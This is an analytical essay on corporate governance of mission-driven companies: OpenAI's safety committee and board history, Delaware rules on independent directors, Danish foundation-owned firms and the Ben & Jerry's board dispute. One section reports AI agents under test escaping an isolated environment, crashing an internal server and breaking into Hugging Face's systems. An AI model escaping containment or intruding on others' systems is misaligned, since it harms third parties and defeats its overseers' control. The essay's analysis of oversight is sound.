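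The public also doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or when. If both formal requests came before October 2025, they show what the committee could do under the old structure but little about the new one. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so the earlier requests would still be relevant, but they would not show how the committee behaves now that the company can offer its investors unlimited returns.

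Weissman's claim was about values, and the testimony is inconclusive on that point. Showing that the committee can impose a stricter standard would require a case in which management argued for a release, the committee refused and the company complied, but no such case is public.

### The pauses and policy changes of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computer environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's account of its preparations for a new model called Astra, the company paused certain training for two weeks after the incident and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had also held back a later model,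 GPT-6.1 Astra.

These costly decisions show that OpenAI sometimes chooses caution, but not that the committee made it do so. In its November account, OpenAI provided for possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by the committee, but did not report what the committee decided. The company also said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The committee may have demanded the pauses or heard about them after management had decided.

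The committee's part in the events before the attack is just as unclear. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test under way, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the flaw and resumed its tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. A committee can veto only decisions that reach it, and staff made these while running tests, well before any release.

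In principle, the agreements give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. Releases are easier to control, since the company has to prepare for each one and can schedule a review. During development, staff may make many small safety decisions in a day, so the committee would need rules about which ones staff must report.

OpenAI's written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, raises a similar difficulty. By early September 2026 the company had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. The document therefore did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. When the company announced on 1 September that Astra had critical cybersecurity abilities,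 the framework still lacked those safeguards. OpenAI had promised in August to add them, and was meanwhile protecting the model with ad hoc measures.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer framework the company only "may" seek their input. Under California law, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the newer framework. Even if the safety committee had to approve every amendment to the Preparedness Framework, a separate document like this one would not count as an amendment. There is no public record of whether the committee approved the newer framework.

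### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board once disagreed with management openly. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them, because the nonprofit controlled the business and the board chose its own members.

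According to Courthouse News, McCauley testified at the Musk trial that the directors were not confident they were getting the information they needed. She accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the board could trust the chief executive, and only partly about how strict OpenAI's safety rules should be. A board that doubts what management tells it cannot judge those rules, however strict it wants them to be.

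Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Even some employees who worked on safety took his side. One of them, Rosie Campbell, later testified that she had seen his return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

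Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat some months later, when the company also added three new directors, according to NTD. Of today's eleven Foundation directors, only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board that dismissed him.

The directors need not have changed their views for this to happen. Suppose a director preferred OpenAI without Altman to OpenAI with him, but preferred either to a company that had lost nearly all its staff. At first she could choose between the first two outcomes, but once the employees threatened to leave, keeping Altman out meant accepting the third. The directors still had their votes, but the threat had changed what they could achieve with them. Here the pressure came from employees and an investor,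 while at some other companies an owner has overridden the guardians.

Congruence was therefore not the only threat to the board's power. In 2023 the directors disagreed with management and acted on it, but they could not sustain their decision without the employees' support. A German constitutional judge keeps her seat even if she displeases the government. OpenAI's directors had no such security, and management could take the staff to a competitor. After the directors' defeat, the board gained members whom Altman's supporters could accept, so the later congruence between the board and management may partly result from that conflict.

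Dismissing a popular chief executive is also an extreme use of power. Employees who would resign over it might accept a month's delay to one model, because a delay would disrupt their lives much less than changing jobs would. This may be why the committee could ask for delays without resistance, while the earlier board could not remove Altman. If so, the committee can use its veto as long as each use does the company little harm, and the two formal delays do not show whether it could stop a product the company depended on financially.

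The agreements of 2025 give the committee some protection that the earlier board lacked. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and California can take a dispute about the memorandum to court. These rules protect the committee as an institution, but they do not give Kolter or Christiano a fixed term, and they would let the Foundation appoint a more agreeable chair, provided that person stayed off the Group's board.

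## Independent directors and special committees in Delaware companies

OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general require most of the Group's directors to be independent. American corporate law developed that requirement for conflicts over money, especially in companies with a controlling shareholder, who has enough votes to choose the board. Suppose a controlling shareholder owns 60% of a listed company and wants it to buy a warehouse from him. For every extra $10 million the company pays, he gains $10 million as the seller and loses $6 million as a shareholder. The other shareholders lose the remaining $4 million.

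Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and most large listed American companies, encourages the controller to seek approval from people who don't share his interest in the price. The approval can come from a special committee of independent directors, the minority shareholders (everyone except the controller), or both. Without it the deal is still lawful, but if a shareholder sues, the controller may have to prove that the price and the process were fair. If he gets the right approvals, judges apply the business judgment rule and rarely interfere. The committee and the minority therefore become veto players only when the controller makes the deal conditional on their consent, which he does to avoid a trial over its fairness.

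### What counts as independent

Stock exchanges define independence mainly by a director's jobs, payments and family. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, excludes anyone the company has employed in the past three years and leaves the company's board to decide whether a director has some other material relationship with the company. Strine (2003) quoted the exchange's newly proposed definition in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery. The definition's open-ended list of relationships that could matter included commercial, banking, legal, charitable and family relationships, but not friendship.

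Under exchange rules, a director is either independent or not, whatever the board is deciding. Delaware judges have traditionally asked whether a director can put the company's interests first in the particular decision at hand. A director might therefore be independent enough to vote on the chief executive's budget but not on whether the company should sue the chief executive.

### The Stanford professors

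In January 2001 Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, sold 29 million of his shares in the company for more than $894 million, and three other directors sold smaller amounts. On 1 March Oracle announced that its earnings would fall short of its forecast. The share price dropped 21% in a day, to little more than half the price at which the four had sold. Shareholders sued them on the company's behalf for trading on inside information.

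Oracle let a special committee decide whether to pursue the case. Its two members, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, were professors at Stanford University who had joined the board after the share sales. The committee's lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee concluded in a 1,110-page report that Oracle should drop the claims.

The plaintiffs then found ties to Stanford that the report had left out. Michael Boskin, one of the accused directors, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest and belonged to the same research institute. Another, Donald Lucas, chaired the institute's advisory board. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation he chaired had given $11.7 million. Ellison had discussed paying for a $170 million scholarship programme there. Lucas, with Boskin's help, had also recruited both professors to Oracle's board.

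None of this gave the professors a financial stake in the outcome. Both had tenure, neither raised money for the university, and they had offered to return their committee fees of $250 an hour if the court thought the payments compromised them. Strine still refused to end the lawsuit. He reasoned that friendship, collegiality and loyalty to an institution influence people, as money does, and that a professor would find it hard to accuse a colleague or a major donor of a crime. He was concerned that these ties would be on Grundfest's mind whichever way he decided. He didn't predict leniency, and thought Grundfest might even be harder on Boskin to avoid the appearance of favouritism.

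The result depended on the burden of proof. According to *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* in H2O's open casebook, a special committee that wants to end a lawsuit must prove its own independence, so ties that might not have mattered earlier in the case can count against it. Strine found that the professors had not proven their independence, and he did not decide whether their conclusion was reasonable. In 2004 his court gave judgment for Ellison and Oracle's finance chief on the insider-trading claims, so the committee may well have been right to recommend dropping them.

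Strine also thought it was easier to refuse a colleague's proposal than to sue him for something he had already done. If he was right, social ties may affect OpenAI's safety committee less when it reviews a planned release than when it oversees the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Judges don't treat every possible influence as disqualifying. In a later Oracle case, the court held that Ellison's mere potential to sway the board did not make him a controller, and it praised an independent committee that had its own advisers (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

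### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

A court examines one committee at a time, but *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) looks for a general pattern across about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2010. It defines directors as "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, on the assumption that the chief executive influenced their selection. On average, 69% of directors were formally independent, but 47% of all directors were co-opted.

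The table shows how four outcomes changed when the co-opted share of the board rose by one standard deviation (32 percentage points, or about three seats on a board of ten). The last column gives the results of a separate test, based on new stock-exchange rules, that provides evidence on causation.

| Outcome | Change with about three more co-opted directors | Test using the 2002 exchange rules |
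|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Weaker by almost two-thirds | Same direction, weakly significant |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, about $345,000 a year | Same direction, significant |
| Sensitivity of the chief executive's wealth to the share price | 12% lower, not significant | No significant effect |
| Capital investment | 3% higher | Same direction, not significant |

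The first result is the most relevant to a body meant to restrain management, because dismissal is a board's strongest sanction. Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which makes the result approximate.

Formal independence explained little about chief executives' dismissals or pay after accounting for co-option, the appointment of directors after the chief executive took office. Boards with more co-opted independent directors were less likely to dismiss chief executives after poor returns and paid them more, while boards with more independent directors who predated the chief executive did the opposite. A company can therefore satisfy the exchange's definition of independence with directors who rarely challenge management, much as an extra veto adds nothing when its holder agrees with the others.

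A board's members can also change while its share of independent directors stays the same. In the companies studied, that share stayed at about 69% throughout a chief executive's tenure, but new independent directors gradually replaced those who had joined before the chief executive took over. A board of ten might have seven independent directors in both the chief executive's first and tenth years, but by the tenth year most of the seven would owe their selection partly to the person they supervise.

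### Social ties and committee seats

In *It pays to have friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined Fortune 100 companies for social ties between directors and the chief executive that exchange rules do not cover, such as having the same university or military service in common. By the usual definition 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted. Compared with boards that met both standards, those that met only the usual one paid chief executives significantly more, tied pay less closely to performance, and were less likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly.

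Shared experiences are a rough measure of friendship. Two people can attend the same university and never meet, or become close friends without sharing any of the listed experiences. Such errors usually make a statistical relationship look weaker than it is, so the measure could understate the effect of friendship. But shared experiences may also lead people to similar views about business, so directors could support the chief executive because they agree with him rather than out of loyalty.

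Stricter formal rules may lead companies to choose directors with ties that the rules don't cover. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the requirements for members of audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts. *Three Essays on Corporate Boards* (Kim, 2009) reports that some companies then replaced members who had financial or family ties to the firm with people who had social ties to the chief executive. These companies manipulated their reported earnings more than companies that chose replacements without such ties.

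Kim also studied who gets committee seats, using 812 annual observations of Fortune 100 companies. When the chief executive helped to assign the seats, directors with financial or family ties to the firm, including its employees, made up 21% of audit committee members, compared with 8% when he did not. On committees that set executive pay, the figures were 12% and 5%. After new rules barred chief executives from assigning the seats, such directors also became less common on finance and executive committees, whose membership the rules did not restrict. This suggests that the chief executive's influence had helped them get those seats, although companies were changing much else in the same years.

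### Why the associations may mislead

These studies show which boards are associated with higher pay and fewer dismissals, but the chief executive may influence both the board's makeup and these outcomes. A chief executive whom the directors rightly value will keep the job after a bad year and stay long enough to see many directors replaced. The board will then look co-opted, and dismissal will look insensitive to poor results, even if no director feels any loyalty to the chief executive.

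Coles and colleagues tried to rule out several such explanations. They compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, and adjusted for how long the chief executive had served. They also used the 2002 exchange rules, which required most companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the current chief executive. Because the exchanges forced this increase in co-opted directors, it was less likely to reflect a company's opinion of its chief executive.

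The results from that test support the findings on pay and, less firmly, on dismissal. But the test assumes that the other reforms of 2002 affected companies in the same way whether or not they already complied. If companies with few independent directors also had weaker accounting controls, those reforms probably affected them more. The size of the pay estimate is another reason for caution. It implies that pay would more than double if a board went from no co-opted directors to only co-opted ones. On the logarithmic scale used in the main analysis, this is nearly four times the effect found there.

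Co-option can also serve shareholders. *External Networking* notes that companies may hire through the chief executive's contacts because those candidates are easier to find and assess, and that friendly boards may receive more information. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found that co-opted boards promote innovation, apparently because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. This could help or hinder a safety committee, because a manager who feels secure may be more willing to report a failed test but also to release a model whose tests are incomplete.

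### Directors whom a controller elects

A chief executive usually influences the choice of directors informally, but a controlling shareholder can decide it by voting. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that ordinary independent directors therefore do a poor job of protecting other investors. A director who opposes the controller may lose her seat at the next election, and public investors have no way to penalize her for approving a bad deal. Having no earlier ties to the controller doesn't change these incentives, because she still needs the controller's votes to be reelected.

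Bebchuk and Hamdani use Google's 2012 share plan as an example. The plan created non-voting shares, which let the company raise money without weakening its founders' control. A committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the terms, but the founders' votes could decide whether those directors kept their seats. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that the committee's approval would have been stronger evidence of a fair deal if public investors had helped choose some of its members, although they don't claim that the committee betrayed investors.

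Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy is a small number of "enhanced-independence" directors. Public investors should at least be able to veto these directors' appointment, re-election and removal, and might decide on re-election and removal themselves. The directors would have the main say over transactions in which the controller's interests conflict with those of other investors, but no special role in business strategy. The United Kingdom, Italy and Israel have introduced versions of this, and Bebchuk and Hamdani helped to design the Israeli reforms. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) build on the proposal.

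Anthropic's trust, which elects three directors without the founders' votes, has a role similar to that of the public investors in Bebchuk and Hamdani's plan. But the plan would be harder to apply to a safety policy, because it depends on separating conflicted decisions from ordinary business. Bebchuk and Hamdani take no position on where to draw that line. Releasing a model earlier is a matter of ordinary strategy, but it is also a decision where commercial interests may conflict with safety.

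Directors also have reasons besides elections to resist a controller. They owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, and they may care about their reputations. Reputation is a stronger motive when outsiders can see who objected, so *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* proposes disclosing more about enhanced-independence directors' views. The legal duty is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because Delaware lets companies shield directors from damages for decisions that were careless but not disloyal.

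Concern for reputation may push a director to approve a bad deal as well as to block one. Investors may admire a director who blocks it, but controllers fill many board seats and may prefer one who approves it. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, disputes the usual view that a director is independent if she has no substantial past or present ties to the controller. The full article, Lin (2021), calls for closer scrutiny of relationships that begin after a deal. A court cannot observe those relationships when the committee votes, but a director may already be hoping for another board seat.

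### Two approvals from different constituencies

Minority shareholders don't depend on the controlling shareholder for a board seat, so their approval can make up for a weakness in the committee's approval. Delaware's Supreme Court considered a deal that required both in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). The financier Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest for $24 a share. It promised from the start not to proceed without the consent of both an independent committee and the holders of a majority of the minority's shares. The committee negotiated the price up to $25, and holders of about 65% of the minority's shares approved.

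The court held that the business judgment rule applies to such a buyout if the controller accepts both conditions at the outset. The committee must be independent, be free to hire its own advisers, have the final power to reject the buyout, and negotiate the price with care. The shareholders must be well informed and free from coercion. The timing matters because a controller who could withdraw one condition later might offer a slightly higher price to avoid the shareholders' vote.

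A committee can study confidential forecasts and bargain with the controller, but its members may want his votes at the next election. Thousands of shareholders can't bargain with him, so they can only accept or reject the final terms, but their own money is at stake. However, most of what they know comes from documents the company sends them, including the committee's recommendation, so they may well repeat the committee's mistakes.

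Bebchuk and Hamdani noted in 2017 that judges insisted on the minority's consent in buyouts but sometimes accepted independent directors' approval alone in other conflicts. The Delaware Supreme Court ended that difference in its *Match Group* ruling of April 2024, which concerned Match's separation from its controlling shareholder, IAC. The court held that a controller who receives a special benefit from any transaction needs both approvals for the protection of the business judgment rule.

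The court also held that every member of the committee must be independent. One of the three members in the *Match* case was a former finance chief of IAC. Because a committee deliberates in private, a member loyal to the controller could influence his colleagues or reveal the worst terms they would accept. A simple voting model misses this effect, since it counts only votes and the other two members could outvote him.

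Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2024) argue in *Control and Its Discontents* that the Delaware courts' growing scepticism about controlled companies conflicts with the economic reasons for limiting controllers' duties, at least outside buyouts and similar transactions. Each additional approval takes time and may prevent a deal that would have benefited everyone. An investor could also buy enough minority shares to hold up a good deal and demand a better price.

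### The statute of 2025

Delaware's legislature reversed much of the *Match* ruling in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, after several prominent companies had reincorporated in other states or threatened to. To gain the statute's protection, a controller who wants to buy out the minority still needs approval from both a committee of disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and refuse, and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. For most other deals in which the controller has a conflict of interest, either approval is enough.

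In the warehouse example, suppose the controller wants the highest price he can get without risking a trial over fairness. The table compares the old and new rules, assuming each body has a maximum price it will accept.

| Committee's maximum | Minority's maximum | Price if both must approve | Price if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $50 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| $45 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million |
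| $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |

In the first row, the committee may be lenient because its members want the controller to re-elect them. In the second, it may have learned something from an appraiser that the shareholders don't know. If both bodies must approve, the stricter one sets the price in each case. If one is enough, the controller can choose the more lenient body, which costs the minority $4 million of the extra $10 million in the first row and $2 million of the extra $5 million in the second. In the third row the two bodies agree, so the price is the same under either rule.

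The statute also makes a director's independence harder to challenge. Courts presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found that she meets the exchange's independence standards. Where the controller's interest is at issue, the board must also have found that she meets those standards in relation to the controller. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with substantial and specific facts about a material interest or relationship. Social ties like those at Stanford could still qualify, but the shareholder would have to show that they were serious enough to impair the director's judgement.

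Under the statute, a controller's role in nominating or electing a director is not, by itself, evidence that the director lacks independence. Bebchuk and Hamdani consider independent directors' reliance on the controller for their seats to be their main defect, and would change the election system that the statute relies on. The statute lets a company give public investors a say over some directors, but it gives a controller little reason to offer one, since an ordinary committee's approval already protects most of his deals.

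Shareholders soon challenged the statute in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally limited the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and cancelled existing claims. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2026 and upheld the statute. In transactions other than buyouts, a controller can therefore still choose which of the two bodies to ask for approval.

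## Guardian boards at Danish foundations and Ben & Jerry's

A controlling shareholder in a Delaware company can usually vote out an independent director who displeases them. Some companies avoid this weakness by giving power to people who choose their own successors. Directors of nonprofit foundations control many of Denmark's largest companies this way. At the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a self-selecting board protected the social mission for about 25 years after Unilever bought the company.

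### Foundations that own companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. The founder of the business usually sets it up towards the end of his life and picks its first board, which generally elects its own members from then on. Danish law does not let him take the shares back. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

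Foundation directors earn a fixed fee, on average about $13,000 a year. Neither shareholders nor a hostile buyer can remove them, and the state regulator can do so only for gross violations. Their companies are about as profitable as others, even though directors on these terms might be expected to neglect the business. To find out why, Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundation-owned companies with one another.

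The foundations differ widely in how independent they are from the companies they own. In 39% of cases, the foundation's board and the company's board overlapped completely, so the directors supervised themselves. Only 7% of the foundations shared no directors with their company. On average, company directors held 55% of the seats on the foundation's board.

In a 2012 version of the research, Hansmann called this separation "managerial distance", according to the Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). The 2018 version renames the measure the Foundation Governance Index and gives a company one point for each feature in the table.

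| Feature that adds a point | Why it might improve performance |
|---|---|
| No more than two people sit on both boards | The foundation can judge the managers from outside |
| The foundation and the company have different addresses | Physical distance encourages objectivity |
| The foundation owns more than one company | Directors can compare the companies' results |
| Private investors own some of the company | They may complain about poor results |
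| The company's minority shares trade publicly | The share price provides an outside assessment |
| The charter sets a general charitable purpose | Directors want profits to give away |

The highest possible score is 5, because minority shares cannot be both private and publicly traded. Only the first two features directly measure the distance between the foundation and the company. Most of the others pressure directors to pay attention to profit, so the index covers more than its earlier name suggests.

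### Distance and profit

The 2018 sample covers 110 companies from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen measured performance by profit before interest and tax as a percentage of assets, which averaged about 5%. After they accounted for size, age, industry and year, each extra point on the index was associated with a return 1.1 percentage points higher. In a simple comparison of averages, companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, and the rest earned 3.8%.

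Returns were highest where company directors held some seats on the foundation's board but no more than a quarter, which usually meant one or two people. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this much overlap keeps a foundation informed without having it judge its own work. Companies with no overlap did worse than average, but there were only about eight of them. Directors of OpenAI's company hold far more than a quarter of the seats on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

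Profit may lead to separation rather than result from it, since a successful company can more easily list its shares or pay for a second office. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen reconstructed the 1998 index for 84 companies. It predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, while high profits in 1998 did not predict a high index later. This counts against the idea that profit leads to separation, though they concede that a single year's profit is a noisy measure and that a longer average might have changed the result.

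The companies may also differ in ways the data do not capture, such as the quality of the business the founder left behind. When Hansmann and Thomsen compared each company with itself over time, the association was no longer statistically significant, but boards changed so little in five years that this test could hardly have found an effect. Hansmann and Thomsen also argue that founders' families and friendships, rather than any theory of good governance, determined most board structures, which would make the comparison between companies fairer. Board separation on its own was only weakly significant, so the evidence is stronger for the whole index than for separate boards.

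If separation does help, it could be because managers find distant directors harder to win over. With each extra point on the index, the odds that a company changed its chief executive in a given year were about 1.6 times as high, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low. This fits Coles and colleagues' finding that American boards with many co-opted directors rarely dismiss a chief executive after poor returns. Hansmann and Thomsen give more weight to another explanation, though their data cannot distinguish between the two. They suggest that distance leads directors to see themselves as the founder's heirs and act as "virtual owners".

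Giving a guardian a full-time staff may not make it independent. Companies whose foundations employed their own chief executive were less profitable, other things being equal. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a person who deals with one company all day may come to identify with it and lead the foundation's board to do the same.

Danish savings banks provide a rougher test. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations, and required most of a foundation's directors to come from the bank's board. Of 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations for poor monitoring. Parliament removed the requirement in 2011. The overlap may have contributed to the failures, but these banks also lacked a successful founder whose example might have guided their directors.

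### Profit and purpose

Return on assets does not measure whether a foundation is faithful to its purpose. Profit and purpose are close in Denmark, where a typical charter puts the company's survival and growth first and gives surplus profits to charity. The foundation and the managers therefore want much the same thing, and a separate board mainly contributes its own judgement, as a like-minded second chamber does. A body that guards an AI safety policy may have to refuse profitable changes, and the Danish results provide little evidence on whether distance from the company would help it do that.

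Thomsen has also found that foundation-owned companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. The lower turnover of managers could reflect patience or deference. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings are a closer measure of purpose than profit is, but the study compares types of owner, not foundations with more or less separate boards.

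### The terms of the Ben & Jerry's sale

Ben & Jerry's had a purpose that could conflict with its owner's profits. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with limited but protected powers. Under the terms described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Unilever appointed two of the eleven directors. The other nine were independent directors, who came at first from the company's existing board and then chose their own successors.

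| Decision | Unilever and the chief executive | Independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the chief executive | Unilever decides | One or two directors give their views first |
| Finances and operations | Primary responsibility | No general power |
| Social mission | Chief executive works with the board | Primary responsibility |
| Licences and use of the trademark | Chief executive acts | A majority can block what it reasonably considers harmful to the brand's integrity |
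| Charitable giving | Company pays, for at least ten years | Board allocates the money |
| Electing and removing independent directors | No vote | Independent directors decide |

The board could thus veto licences but had only a right to be consulted about the chief executive. It also had no staff of its own to carry out its decisions, because every employee ultimately reported to the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed.

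For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board says Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 after the directors objected. If so, the board changed a decision at some cost to Unilever, and the public learned of it only from a lawsuit years later.

### The dispute over the West Bank

Anuradha Mittal, who ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling there, and Israeli law prohibits a company from refusing to sell in particular places. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement.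 The board then told NBC News that the announcement did not reflect its position.

The directors held that sales in the West Bank were inconsistent with the company's values and the integrity of its brand. Unilever later described Mittal as "recklessly" focused on the conflict. Fried and Reiter also think the board exceeded its mandate, because the 2000 terms called the mission "nonpartisan" and allowed it to evolve only in line with its history, which concerned matters such as farming and the environment. But the mission statement also refers to eliminating injustice in "international communities", which gave the directors some basis for their reading.

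At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, including $111 million of shares in New York's fund. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within days of the announcement, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, so the board's decision cannot account for the whole fall. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, after a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

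Zinger had meanwhile sued, and Unilever settled with him in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories it controls, under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He therefore no longer needed a licence, which the board could have blocked. The independent directors sued Unilever for breaching the 2000 agreements, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, and later fixed the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. It also agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent.

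### Money, information and membership

The settlement led to new disputes over money. Unilever refused the first groups Mittal selected because they supported a boycott of Israel, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year from the company and had independent directors among its trustees. Unilever said the trustees had resisted "basic oversight" by its auditors. Unilever had an ordinary reason to ask where the money went, particularly since a watchdog had complained to the tax authorities in 2021 about the foundation's $104,000 payment to the Oakland Institute. The complaint did not establish wrongdoing, and the cut also deprived the directors' allies of money during a lawsuit.

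The board brought that lawsuit in November 2024 over what the company could say as well as what Unilever owed. The directors alleged that Unilever had blocked four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, intimidated staff, and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members. They later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and refused to discuss how a planned spin-off would affect the board's powers. Unilever denied the original claims. It also dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, and the company accused Unilever of punishing him for supporting its activism.

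In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the two directors the owner had appointed.

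Term limits are useful because long service can make directors too comfortable. Under the Danish governance code, for example, directors of listed companies no longer count as independent after 12 years. But a limit that applies to past service also lets an owner remove particular people without claiming a right to dismiss them. The former directors called the changes "corporate overreach" and asked the court for permission to challenge them. The board lost its power through a change of rules, just as governments changed rules to weaken parliamentary vetoes once they became restrictive. In the board's case, the new rules changed who could hold the veto without changing its wording.

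Magnum says the problem was Mittal's conduct. In September 2026 it said she had been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). If true, this would have been a reason to remove her regardless of her views on Israel. The allegation comes from the company that wrote the rule excluding her and was defending itself against her colleagues, so it needs independent support.

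### A new board

On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the board's lawsuit. According to RetailDetail's *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry's tegen Unilever*, the judge dismissed seven of the ten claims entirely and another in part. The two that survived in full concern overdue payments to Ben & Jerry's and to the Palestinian almond farmers, so winning them would not return the former directors to their seats. The case continues against Magnum.

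Five days later, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors: civil rights lawyer Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte. A search firm had helped assess candidates' experience and agreement with the company's mission. Cohen responded that Magnum had illegally dismantled the old board and had no authority to appoint a new one. A Ben & Jerry's spokeswoman replied that Magnum had no role in the appointments, as Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk* reports.

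It matters who made the appointments because the 2000 rules left them to the independent directors, and none remained. The newcomers' careers in activism suggest that they may want things Magnum does not. But they also know how their predecessors lost their seats, which could make them more cautious than their views suggest. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the issue was whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

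### Can a guardian do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because nobody outside the board can replace them and their pay doesn't reward them for serving the mission well. They may therefore impose large costs on investors and still defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

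Fried and Reiter find it in both companies where investors had no way to remove the guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell there. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and most of them then lost their seats. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which investors can reportedly end, but acknowledge that this makes its trustees more likely to do too little. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

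An obvious reply is that a guardian who never imposes a cost has a redundant veto. Fried and Reiter accept much of this. They write that harm to investors alone does not show that the arrangement failed, since the guardians might have advanced the mission at the investors' expense. They therefore also have to show that the mission suffered.

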